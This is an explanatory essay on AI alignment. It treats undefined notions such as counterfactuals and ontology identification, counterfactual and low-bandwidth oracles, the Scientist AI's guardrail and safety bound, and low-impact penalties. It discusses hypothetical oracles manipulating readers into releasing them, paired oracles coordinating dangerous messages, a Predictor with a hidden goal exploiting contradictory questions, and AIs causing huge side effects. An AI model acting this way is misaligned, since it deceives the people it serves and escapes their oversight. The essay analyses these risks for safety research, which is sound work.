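# Unsolved concepts that many AI alignment proposals share: counterfactuals, agents, ontologies and independence

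## Four notions that alignment proposals use without defining

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. Part of the problem is engineering, since training can go wrong in ordinary ways. Another part is specification. Before anyone can train a system towards a goal, someone has to state the goal in a form that a computer can act on. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* divides a capable AI into a world model, which represents the world and predicts what will happen, a search procedure, which finds plans, and a target, which determines what the search looks for. Many alignment proposals describe the target, or a limit on how the AI may pursue it, in words that people understand but that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

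A primitive is a notion that a proposal uses as a building block without defining it. Counterfactuals, agents, ontologies and independence are four primitives that recur in alignment proposals.

- A **counterfactual** is a statement about what would have happened had something been different from what it was or will be. "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train."
- **Agent detection** means deciding, from a description of the world, which parts of it are agents and what they pursue. Someone at a window sees a cyclist riding up the street and a plastic bag blowing up the same street, and never confuses the two.
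- **Ontology identification** means finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to a concept that humans care about. (An ontology is the set of concepts and variables in which a mind or a model describes the world.) A bookkeeper who inherits another firm's ledgers has a small version of the problem: the rent must be in there somewhere, perhaps spread over three columns with other names.
- **Independence** is the absence of a connection between two things. Two witnesses who have never met and who tell the same story are worth more than two who had lunch together first.

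People do all of this without effort, so they easily underrate how hard it is to write down. In *The Plan*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth lists as an open problem how to identify any agents in a physical system and what they are optimizing for. The same list includes whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent at all, and whether a trained neural network contains smaller agents. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes his attempt at a toy version of agent detection on a real system. He took a set of differential equations that describe how *E. coli* steers by chemical signals, and looked inside them for a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest probabilistic world models. The equations for the match were linear, so he could solve them, but the answer was extremely unstable numerically. The definition of a match was too loose to pin one down. This was one test with one crude kind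 of model, but Wentworth seems right that the obvious definitions leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing.

The standard example of ontology identification is an AI that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what diamond is but not where to find it in the AI's model. Suppose they know only the physics of classical atoms, and build an AI whose every hypothesis is a universe of such atoms. Because the real universe is quantum mechanical, the simplest hypothesis the AI can fit to its data is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the AI's webcam. The AI would try to maximize diamond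 in the imagined universe outside that computer. New physics is an exotic case, as Arbital's article notes. A learning system would probably hit the same problem much earlier, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Observing and intervening

Counterfactuals are better understood than the other three notions, because statisticians and philosophers have a working theory of them. The theory uses conditional probability, expected utility and causal graphs. The probability of A conditional on an observation B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for better, and an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. A causal graph is a set of variables with an arrow from each one to the variables it directly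 affects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small example. On 20% of days, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. On those days she has a 0.9 probability of eating a banana and the same probability of getting a migraine. On other days, each probability is 0.1. The graph has an arrow from the deficiency to the banana and another from the deficiency to the migraine, but none between the banana and the migraine.

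Suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eating a banana. She eats one on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and on 18% of days she eats one and is deficient, so the chance that she is deficient is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Her chance of a migraine is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 65%. Now suppose the colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana, whatever she would have done by herself. This banana is no evidence about her potassium, so the chance of a deficiency stays at 20% and the chance of a migraine is 26%.

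The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the second quantity as P(migraine | do(banana)). To compute it, one deletes every arrow that points into the banana variable, sets the variable's value, and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose Cheryl gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. If she treats her eating as an observation, eating has an expected utility of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she gives up bananas. If she treats it as an intervention, the figures are −4.2 and −5.2, so she eats. Most people find the second answer sensible, since the banana is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a defense of the first method, which is that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she should remove the arrow into the banana from her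 model, and the two calculations then agree.

A counterfactual adds a step before the intervention, which is to update on everything that actually happened. Suppose Cheryl ate a banana on Tuesday and got a migraine, and we want to know whether she would have got it without the banana. We update on Tuesday's events, then remove the banana, then work out the consequences. Nothing in the graph leads from the banana to the migraine, so she would certainly still have got it. The chance of a migraine on a morning without a banana is therefore 12% if someone merely observes that she did not eat one, 26% if someone takes the banana away, and 100% if we ask what would have happened on Tuesday.

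All of this requires someone to supply the graph. A world model an AI has learned for itself does not come with labelled variables and arrows, so a designer who wants to use it to evaluate a counterfactual may have to solve ontology identification first.

The recipe also has no obvious meaning for logical counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if a fixed computation had given a different output. For example, suppose a program returns "yes" on a certain input. We can ask what would have happened if it had returned "no", even though the code and the input make that impossible. Some theories of choice are built on such questions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) examines one of these theories, functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The theory requires interventions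 on logical variables instead of the physical ones in Pearl's framework, and the paper notes that this would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

### Three senses of independence

"Independent" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they come apart.

Two events are statistically independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their individual probabilities, so learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. For example, two fair dice thrown in separate rooms both show a six with probability 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36.

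Causal independence means that no intervention on one thing would change the other. Cheryl's bananas and migraines are causally independent but strongly connected statistically. A cause can also be statistically independent of its effect. Suppose Billy will throw a rock at a window if and only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws, and her rock breaks the window. She clearly caused the breakage, but her throwing is no evidence about whether the window breaks, because it breaks whether she throws or not.

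Logical dependence is a connection that comes from what is being computed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Nothing passes between them, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. The machines have a common cause in their shared engineering history, which explains why both are calculators but doesn't specify the number 7336. Someone who knew every wire in both machines but had not yet done the sum would be unsure what they would display, and would still expect the displays to match. By contrast, the sum and the millionth digit of pi look logically independent, because working out one doesn't seem to help with the other.

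The textbook definition cannot express that last contrast. Standard probability theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, and a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence assigns 1 to every correct sum as well. Since 1 × 1 = 1, any two such truths count as independent, including the two identical sums. A useful notion of logical independence has to apply to reasoners who have not finished calculating.

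### Why work on shared obstacles first

If several proposals need the same undefined notion, there is a case for working on that notion before choosing among them. Wentworth made this case in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), where he calls a subproblem that blocks many different plans a robust bottleneck.

Wentworth contrasts a high-school student who wants to become a doctor with an engineer in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. The student can follow known steps, but nobody had built such an amplifier, the existing theories did not work, and any particular plan was likely to rest on some wrong assumption. Wentworth advises the engineer to get good at making prototypes quickly, including ones from odd materials, to find ways of seeing the fields and charge densities inside them, and to work out which variables must be controlled to reproduce a strange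 result. Those skills would have helped with almost any design, and they might have led the engineer to discover that the purity of the silicon mattered a great deal.

The reasoning is that surprises are certain in a field like this, but a subproblem that blocks most of the plans people can think of will probably also block the ones they haven't thought of, including whichever one they end up using. As an example, Wentworth says he had planned to aim AI at human values and then came to prefer corrigibility (roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it), yet his research priorities hardly changed. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he was still choosing his work this way, and most of it went into natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds converge on the same concepts.

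Other researchers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, arrived at the same cluster of problems from different agendas, which he also counts as evidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because alignment theorists read each other constantly, so their conclusions aren't independent. Generalizing from known plans to unknown ones has a similar weakness. If everyone who drafts plans shares an assumption about what advanced AI will be like, a bottleneck common to all the plans may come from that assumption, and a plan by someone outside the group could avoid it. The argument gives a decent reason to start with shared obstacles but does not establish that they are unavoidable.

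### A test for missing concepts

Alignment proposals can fail because they lack data, money or computing power, or because they rely on undefined concepts. To tell these cases apart, we can assume unlimited computing power and training that always finds the system that scores best on whatever objective the designers write down. If the designers still can't write the proposal down, the problem is conceptual.

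The test comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers picked problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Chess illustrates the idea. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. The search is finite because a rule ends the game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large to carry out. A machine did not beat the world champion for another 47 years. Still, Shannon knew what a machine would have to do to play chess, while Poe lacked that understanding and could not have gained it from faster gears.

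MIRI gives the example of an AI that makes diamonds, which nobody yet knows how to program, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. Brute force would find programs that predict the AI's sensory input extremely well, but nobody has a rule for working out from these programs how much diamond there is.

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), Wentworth explains why such an unrealistic setting is fair. Removing a constraint cannot make a problem harder, since any solution to the real problem also solves the relaxed one. He cautions in the comments that the failure of one idealized algorithm shows little, because the designer is free to use another. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only when no known method works.

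One can cheat on the test without meaning to. A reference article on the method, *unbounded analysis*, imagines a philosopher who analyses chess in terms of the "ideal goodness" of a move, gives it a symbol, and discovers only when starting to program that the symbol stands for nothing anyone can compute. The article also warns against assuming the hard part away. For example, one could explain how an AI could trust a successor by letting it simulate the successor exactly, but this removes the interesting question because the successor must then be smaller than the AI that builds it.

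Statistical independence passes the test given a probability distribution, and ordinary interventions pass it given a causal graph. Logical counterfactuals and agent detection fail it. In *The Plan*, Wentworth lists one agent-detection problem, working out a person's goals from an atomically precise scan of their brain, body and surroundings, and he knows of no general way to do it even with unlimited computing power.

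It is less clear how much failing to define these notions matters in practice. People recognize agents without a definition, and a network that learns from people may learn to do the same. MIRI concedes a similar point, saying that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without formal probability theory. Without it, though, they could not have stated their assumptions or known under what conditions their methods break down.

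### Other ways to divide the difficulty

These four primitives are one way of cutting up the problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, cut it differently. Their subject is the embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and acts on, unlike someone playing a video game from outside the screen. They divide the difficulties into four areas:

- decision theory: how such an agent can compare its options when its own choice is just another fact about the world;
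- embedded world-models: how it can model a world much larger than itself;
- robust delegation: how it can build a more intelligent successor that stays true to its goals;
- subsystem alignment: how it can avoid containing parts that work against the whole.

The items on the two lists do not correspond one to one. Counterfactuals fall mostly under decision theory. Ontology identification falls under both world-models and delegation, since in delegation the successor has to learn its goals from a predecessor that may not use the right concepts. Demski and Garrabrant insist that their four areas are all parts of a single problem.

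*My decomposition of the alignment problem* divides the problem into what designers can settle before an AI has a world model and what they can settle only afterwards. It also explains why clean divisions are useful. If a problem splits into two independent halves with a thousand candidate solutions each, a researcher has two thousand candidates to check, but if the halves interact, there may be a million combinations. The four notions don't separate this cleanly. A researcher needs some idea of what a world model's variables stand for to find an agent in it, and has to find the agent before asking what it would have done otherwise.

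## An AI that answers as if nobody will read the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It may still cause trouble because people act on its answers, even though it looks safer than an AI that acts for itself. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts share prices and is rewarded for being right. Suppose it predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust the system enough, they sell, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets its full reward.

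A prediction that affects its own outcome is usually called "performative". Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem to a long debate about whether anyone can publish a correct forecast of social events, given that people will react to it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can allow for the reaction and still come true. But there may be several such forecasts, and an AI that picks one of them is deciding what will happen.

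### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead its readers to release it, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Its designers could shut it down before anyone reads its answer and give it no reward. The oracle would then have no reason to manipulate people, but it would also have no reason to give useful answers.

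Their counterfactual oracle gets round this with a random draw:

1. People ask about a quantity that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers.
3. With some small probability, the draw hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
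5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If the profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability, an answer of 6 scores −4 on average and an answer of 8 scores −8 on average.

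The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased unread, so its best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect F. The oracle would get no reward for persuading readers to release it, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

This scheme avoids the need to define a counterfactual. The question "what would happen if nobody read this?" normally requires a causal model, but here the answer sometimes does go unread, and the oracle can learn from those cases. Because the draw is random, an erasure carries no other information about the world, so observing one and imposing one lead to the same prediction. Everitt and colleagues draw the scheme as two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, so the oracle gains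 nothing by influencing its readers. Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning uses a related construction for agents that people may need to switch off.

### A worked example, and the price of rare erasures

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody sees the forecasts, the companies' profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see a company's forecast, its profit is the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the forecast.

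For the company that would earn 6, the network learns to answer 6, and when people read this the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. In the experiment, only the error on erased answers fell to zero. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the formula implies that published forecasts are off by about 4.4 (root mean squared error), however long the network trains.

An oracle rewarded on its published answers would seem to do better. It would look for a forecast q that satisfies q = 4.2 + 0.6q and answer 10.5. The profit would then be exactly 10.5, 75% more than the company would have earned without any forecast. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy so that it has no reason to influence the outcome.

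The oracle also learns slowly, because only hidden answers are scored. If the draw hides one answer in 100 and the oracle needs 2,000 scored answers to become reliable, it must answer about 200,000 questions. Hiding answers more often would speed this up, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for. Each hidden answer also needs a real outcome to be scored against. If a doctor asks whether a treatment works and the draw hides the answer, someone still has to try the treatment.

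Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the scheme is close to ordinary machine learning, since "erasure" just means that an episode has become training data. The advantage is that the oracle can't tell in advance which questions will be used for training, so it can't behave well on those and badly on the rest. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* optimistically argues that a sophisticated system that also learns from unlabelled data would need about as much data as one that learns without any labels. That seems plausible for systems that learn most of what they know before anyone scores an answer, but it doesn't help with questions that take ten years to settle.

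Consulting a second oracle can defeat this safeguard. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, people must not ask another oracle the same question. The original oracle could anticipate the second question, and would then predict a world in which people read the other oracle's answer.

The same thing can happen by accident if two firms run counterfactual oracles with separate draws. Suppose each draw hides one answer in 100. When one firm's answer is hidden, people still read the other firm's answer 99% of the time. If both oracles learn to answer o, the best answer satisfies o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6, which gives about 10.4. That is almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though both firms followed the design. With a shared draw that hides both answers at once, the oracles would answer 6 again. The design therefore requires the scored outcomes to be causally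 independent of every similar oracle's answers, which no single firm can arrange.

### Limiting what an oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers its designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no.

Several answers that are each short enough to be safe can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the oracles may each gain by writing half of a message that persuades people to release them. The designers can prevent this by checking the first oracle's half, giving it its reward and shutting it down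 before they start the second. For the same reason, the reward for one answer must not depend on what happens after later questions.

The design can handle some questions that are hard to score. To find out which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for both the project the oracle chooses and a random one from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

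It still allows self-fulfilling predictions, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. To tell these kinds of question apart, the designers need to know what would have happened if the oracle had stayed silent, which is again a counterfactual.

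### From erased answers to imagined ones

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a much more ambitious oracle. Their Scientist AI would generate theories that explain its data, then use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of ways to affect the world, goals, and intelligence. They aim to limit the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

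The 2025 proposal uses counterfactual questions as one of several precautions. A user asks how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. Unlike in Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme, the deletion is only hypothetical.

This removes the need for erasures but creates another problem. If the data rule out the assumption, the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero, and every answer is equally correct. For example, if the data make it certain that people at the laboratory read every answer, they contradict the assumption that nobody reads this one, and the system can answer anything without penalty. A system with a hidden goal could use this freedom to pursue it. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions with contradictory or very improbable assumptions, and asking a second copy of the system whether revealing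 the answer would be harmful. Random erasures avoid the problem because they have a known probability above zero.

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual reading even when it is well defined. People who ask the AI a question and read its answer already know, when they ask, that they won't be in the world where nobody reads it. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes that unread world instead of the one they are in.

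In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 0.4. But reading this makes the founder and her investors somewhat less enthusiastic, and under Heitzig's formula for their reaction, the chance drops to about 0.31.

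The objection is more about usefulness than safety, because the counterfactual oracle still has no reason to manipulate the founder. A reader who knew how people react could correct for the difference, but that correction is the difficult part of the forecast, and many people would consult an oracle because they can't make it themselves.

### Answers that remain true after people read them

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can take its readers into account. Its Predictor, Q, gives the probability Q(y | x) that a statement y is true given x. The Scaffold, which is separate code, decides which answers to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how much each release would increase the risk of harm.

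The Predictor has to treat a released answer as an intervention. If it treated "the system answered 0.9" as an observation, it would conclude that this startup was probably good already, because good startups tend to get high answers. Someone who sees Cheryl eat a banana and concludes that she is short of potassium is making the same kind of inference. With do(answer = 0.9), the answer can change what the Predictor expects to happen later but not what it believes about the past.

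The system can then look for an answer that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

The released probability q must equal the probability that the Predictor would give after allowing for the effect of releasing q. The same condition, applied to expected profit, gave 10.5 for the company above. There may be more than one solution, or none, in which case the Scaffold can release an answer that nearly satisfies the condition.

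The startup has solutions at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The one at 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announces 0.82, the chance becomes about 0.823, and repeated announcements raise it to 0.9. If it announces 0.78, the chance falls to about 0.776, and repeated announcements lower it to 0.1.

Someone or something has to choose between these answers, and the choice may decide whether the company survives. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. It might, for example, pick the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, with a fixed rule determining which set.

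It isn't enough to ask that the outcome of announcing a set lie inside the set. The set containing only 0.1 passes this test and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the choice is still there. The full range from 0 to 1 also passes and says nothing. Heitzig's stricter condition takes into account that readers may settle on any part of the set and act on that. Let f(C′) be the probability of success if readers act on the set C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

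C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The answer is then the set of exactly those outcomes that result from some way of narrowing it down. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, because allowing more values can only add outcomes.

The oracle can build the set from nothing. It starts with the outcome of saying nothing, 0.4, then adds the outcome of announcing 0.4, about 0.31, then the outcomes of announcing any combination of those, and so on. In Heitzig's version of the story, vague answers also unsettle the founder and pull the outcome towards 0.4. The result is the whole range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. (In simpler cases, where a range of values never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its members and higher forecasts never lower the outcome, Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the outcome of silence to the self-fulfilling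 value that repeated forecasts would reach.)

The optimistic solutions, 0.8 and 0.9, are missing because the process starts at 0.4 and never gets past the threshold at 0.8. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-consistent number, which gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Neither rule lets the AI choose its answer, but the founder gets very different answers from the two, and Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. The answer still influences the outcome even when the AI has no choice. A founder who reads the first set is likely to end up with a poor chance of success, although an announcement of 0.9 would have come true.

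The method also relies heavily on counterfactuals. The oracle needs an estimate of what would happen after every announcement it might make, but only the one it makes has an observable outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

### Training that ignores consequences

Interventions let the Predictor foresee the effects of its answers, but its designers must ensure that training doesn't reward it for causing them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, which means that the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not favour a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. Training may still penalize it for predicting the future less well than its fixed data allow. If people later observe the effects of its answers, they may add these observations to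 the data for a future training run.

This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, but also less formal kinds of selection. A developer who kept whichever version of the AI customers liked best would break the rule, even without writing a reward function.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. A relabelling of future random events might, for example, swap heads and tails in every coin toss after training. If the relabelling changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version identically.

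Such a symmetry can prevent some kinds of steering, as a small example shows. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the probability that it moves up equals whatever the Predictor announces, within the limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't stop the Predictor from steering the number to 7 by announcing "probably up" below 7 and "probably down" above it. But if the Predictor respects the mirror symmetry between up and down, then announcing "probably up" at 3 means it must announce "probably down" at −3. It therefore can't push the number up from both places, as steering to 7 would require. It can still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

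Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior, the ideal probabilities that the Predictor learns to approximate, has this invariance. They give only an informal argument that rewarding consequences would violate the formal rule, and leave the exact relationship between the two versions for future work. The formal rule is also hard to check by observing a system from outside.

In the terms of the previous section, consequence-invariance requires causal independence. If someone changed what would happen after release, training would still produce the same Predictor. This doesn't guarantee statistical independence, because dangerous Predictors might happen to share some feature that training favours for other reasons.

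### The bound on dangerous predictors

The paper's main safety theorem limits how much this can matter. It uses the following terms:

- **H** is a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight.
- A Predictor is **dangerous** if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers set. (The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.)
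- A **loss band** is a group of Predictors with nearly the same training loss, so all of them are about equally far from the posterior.
- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

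P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it can't exceed that product either. Suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and that training multiplies this by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

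The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues argue are both small, without proving it. They argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

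Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Even so, the example may greatly understate the danger, because a neural network's mistakes often have a common source. If a Predictor has learned that slow emotional manipulation isn't harmful, it may approve all 10,000 messages because of that one error. If one Predictor in 1,000 had this flaw, the fraction would be 1/1,000. The paper's appendix notes a similar possibility, that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which Predictors vary easily.

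The numbers would also be hard to measure. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band, but failing to find any would not establish it. Sampling networks at random would reveal little about the loss bands that training reaches, because random networks are almost never as accurate as trained ones.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no hint of it. The theorem separately assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up. Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result, which needs only the safety assumption and the claim that the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows. That result doesn't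 rule out dangerous Predictors along the way.

### What the statements mean

The guardrail queries the Predictor about whether an answer would cause harm. This raises the ontology identification problem in language, because the Predictor must interpret "harm" and the rest of the question roughly as people do.

Bengio and colleagues first separate facts from claims. Measurements and proven theorems enter the data as facts, while most text enters as a record that someone said something. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true. The truth of the claim is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain the records. The paper specifies what this sorting of the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

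But the Predictor's data rarely show whether such a claim is true, so the variable labelled "X is true" might come to represent "well-informed people would say X" instead. Both interpretations fit the data about equally well wherever informed people are right. They give different answers when the system has learned something that people don't know, which is when a guardrail matters most.

Bengio and colleagues expect their AI to learn the intended meaning of a statement because that meaning explains the data most simply. If a compound has some property, that one fact explains many measurements, papers, translations and arguments, while a distorted meaning would need extra detail to fit them all. They propose to test this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. But they acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee that a statement has its intended meaning, and they list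 adequate semantics among their assumptions. They also say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows, because the network may have beliefs it cannot put into words.

Interventions depend on meaning as well. The framework cannot distinguish a causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one in which its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms, although the two models imply different results when someone intervenes on either variable. The paper's formal language does not include statements with do(), which Bengio and colleagues leave for later work.

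They reply to the remaining doubts about meaning that a misunderstanding is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated, harmful errors, and that Predictors with such errors should be rare. This brings the problem back to R_shell. A single misunderstood word is one of the easier ways for thousands of errors to be coordinated.

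## Penalising side effects by comparison with doing nothing

Erasing some of an oracle's answers at random makes the counterfactual "nobody read this" really happen some of the time. Stuart Armstrong, who helped design that scheme, had earlier used a similar chance event in a proposal for AIs that act in the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) observe that harmless goals can become dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues them. For example, an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet. Designers could try to list everything the AI must not do, but the list would keep growing with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead penalize the AI for changing the world in any important way.

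Their low-impact AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. The task score has a ceiling that the AI can easily get close to, while R has none, so no quantity of paperclips can pay for a very large impact.

Impact means a difference from some other course of events, and Armstrong and Levinstein compare the real world with one in which the AI was never switched on. In their setup, the signal that switches on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the event that the signal arrives, the penalty R measures how far the probabilities of future events given X differ from their probabilities given not-X. The probabilities given not-X are well defined because the gas could really block the signal. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that a causal or counterfactual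 comparison might be better, but conditioning should give nearly the same answer when the gas acts at random.

The arrangement is weaker than random erasure in that a running AI never observes the world in which it stayed off, so it has to predict that world. People there would probably also notice the failure and try the switch again, and Armstrong and Levinstein need further patches to rule this out.

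Every action moves some atoms, so the two worlds always differ. To ignore trivial differences, Armstrong and Levinstein describe a world by a long list of varied quantities, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for the list, one possible penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

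This version can assign almost no penalty to human extinction. Suppose the list contains 100 quantities that behave like fair coins and one that records whether humanity survives. Without the AI, humanity survives and each combination of coin results has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI kills everyone and leaves the coins alone, the probability moves to the combinations in which humanity is extinct, again with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each. The largest single difference is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the penalty is practically zero. Adding up all the differences instead gives 2, the highest possible value, so the penalty can depend heavily on the choice of formula. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest difference as only one option.

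The designers also have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the AI might go straight from useless to dangerous, and some tasks may have no safe setting.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to get a large benefit from low-impact AIs. In their example, a laser could deflect an approaching asteroid. One AI works out the horizontal aim and another the vertical, and each is required to have a low impact only if the other is off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so each AI can give the right number, and together they save the Earth. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running, because it would then have to assume the other is off despite evidence that it is on.

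### Three baselines

Most later work compares particular states of the world instead of probability distributions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the penalty into a baseline, which is the state used for comparison, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. They compare three baselines:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
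- The **inaction** baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, with its earlier actions left as they were.

Two examples use a conveyor belt. In the first, a vase will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off the belt. In the second, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent has an unrelated errand.

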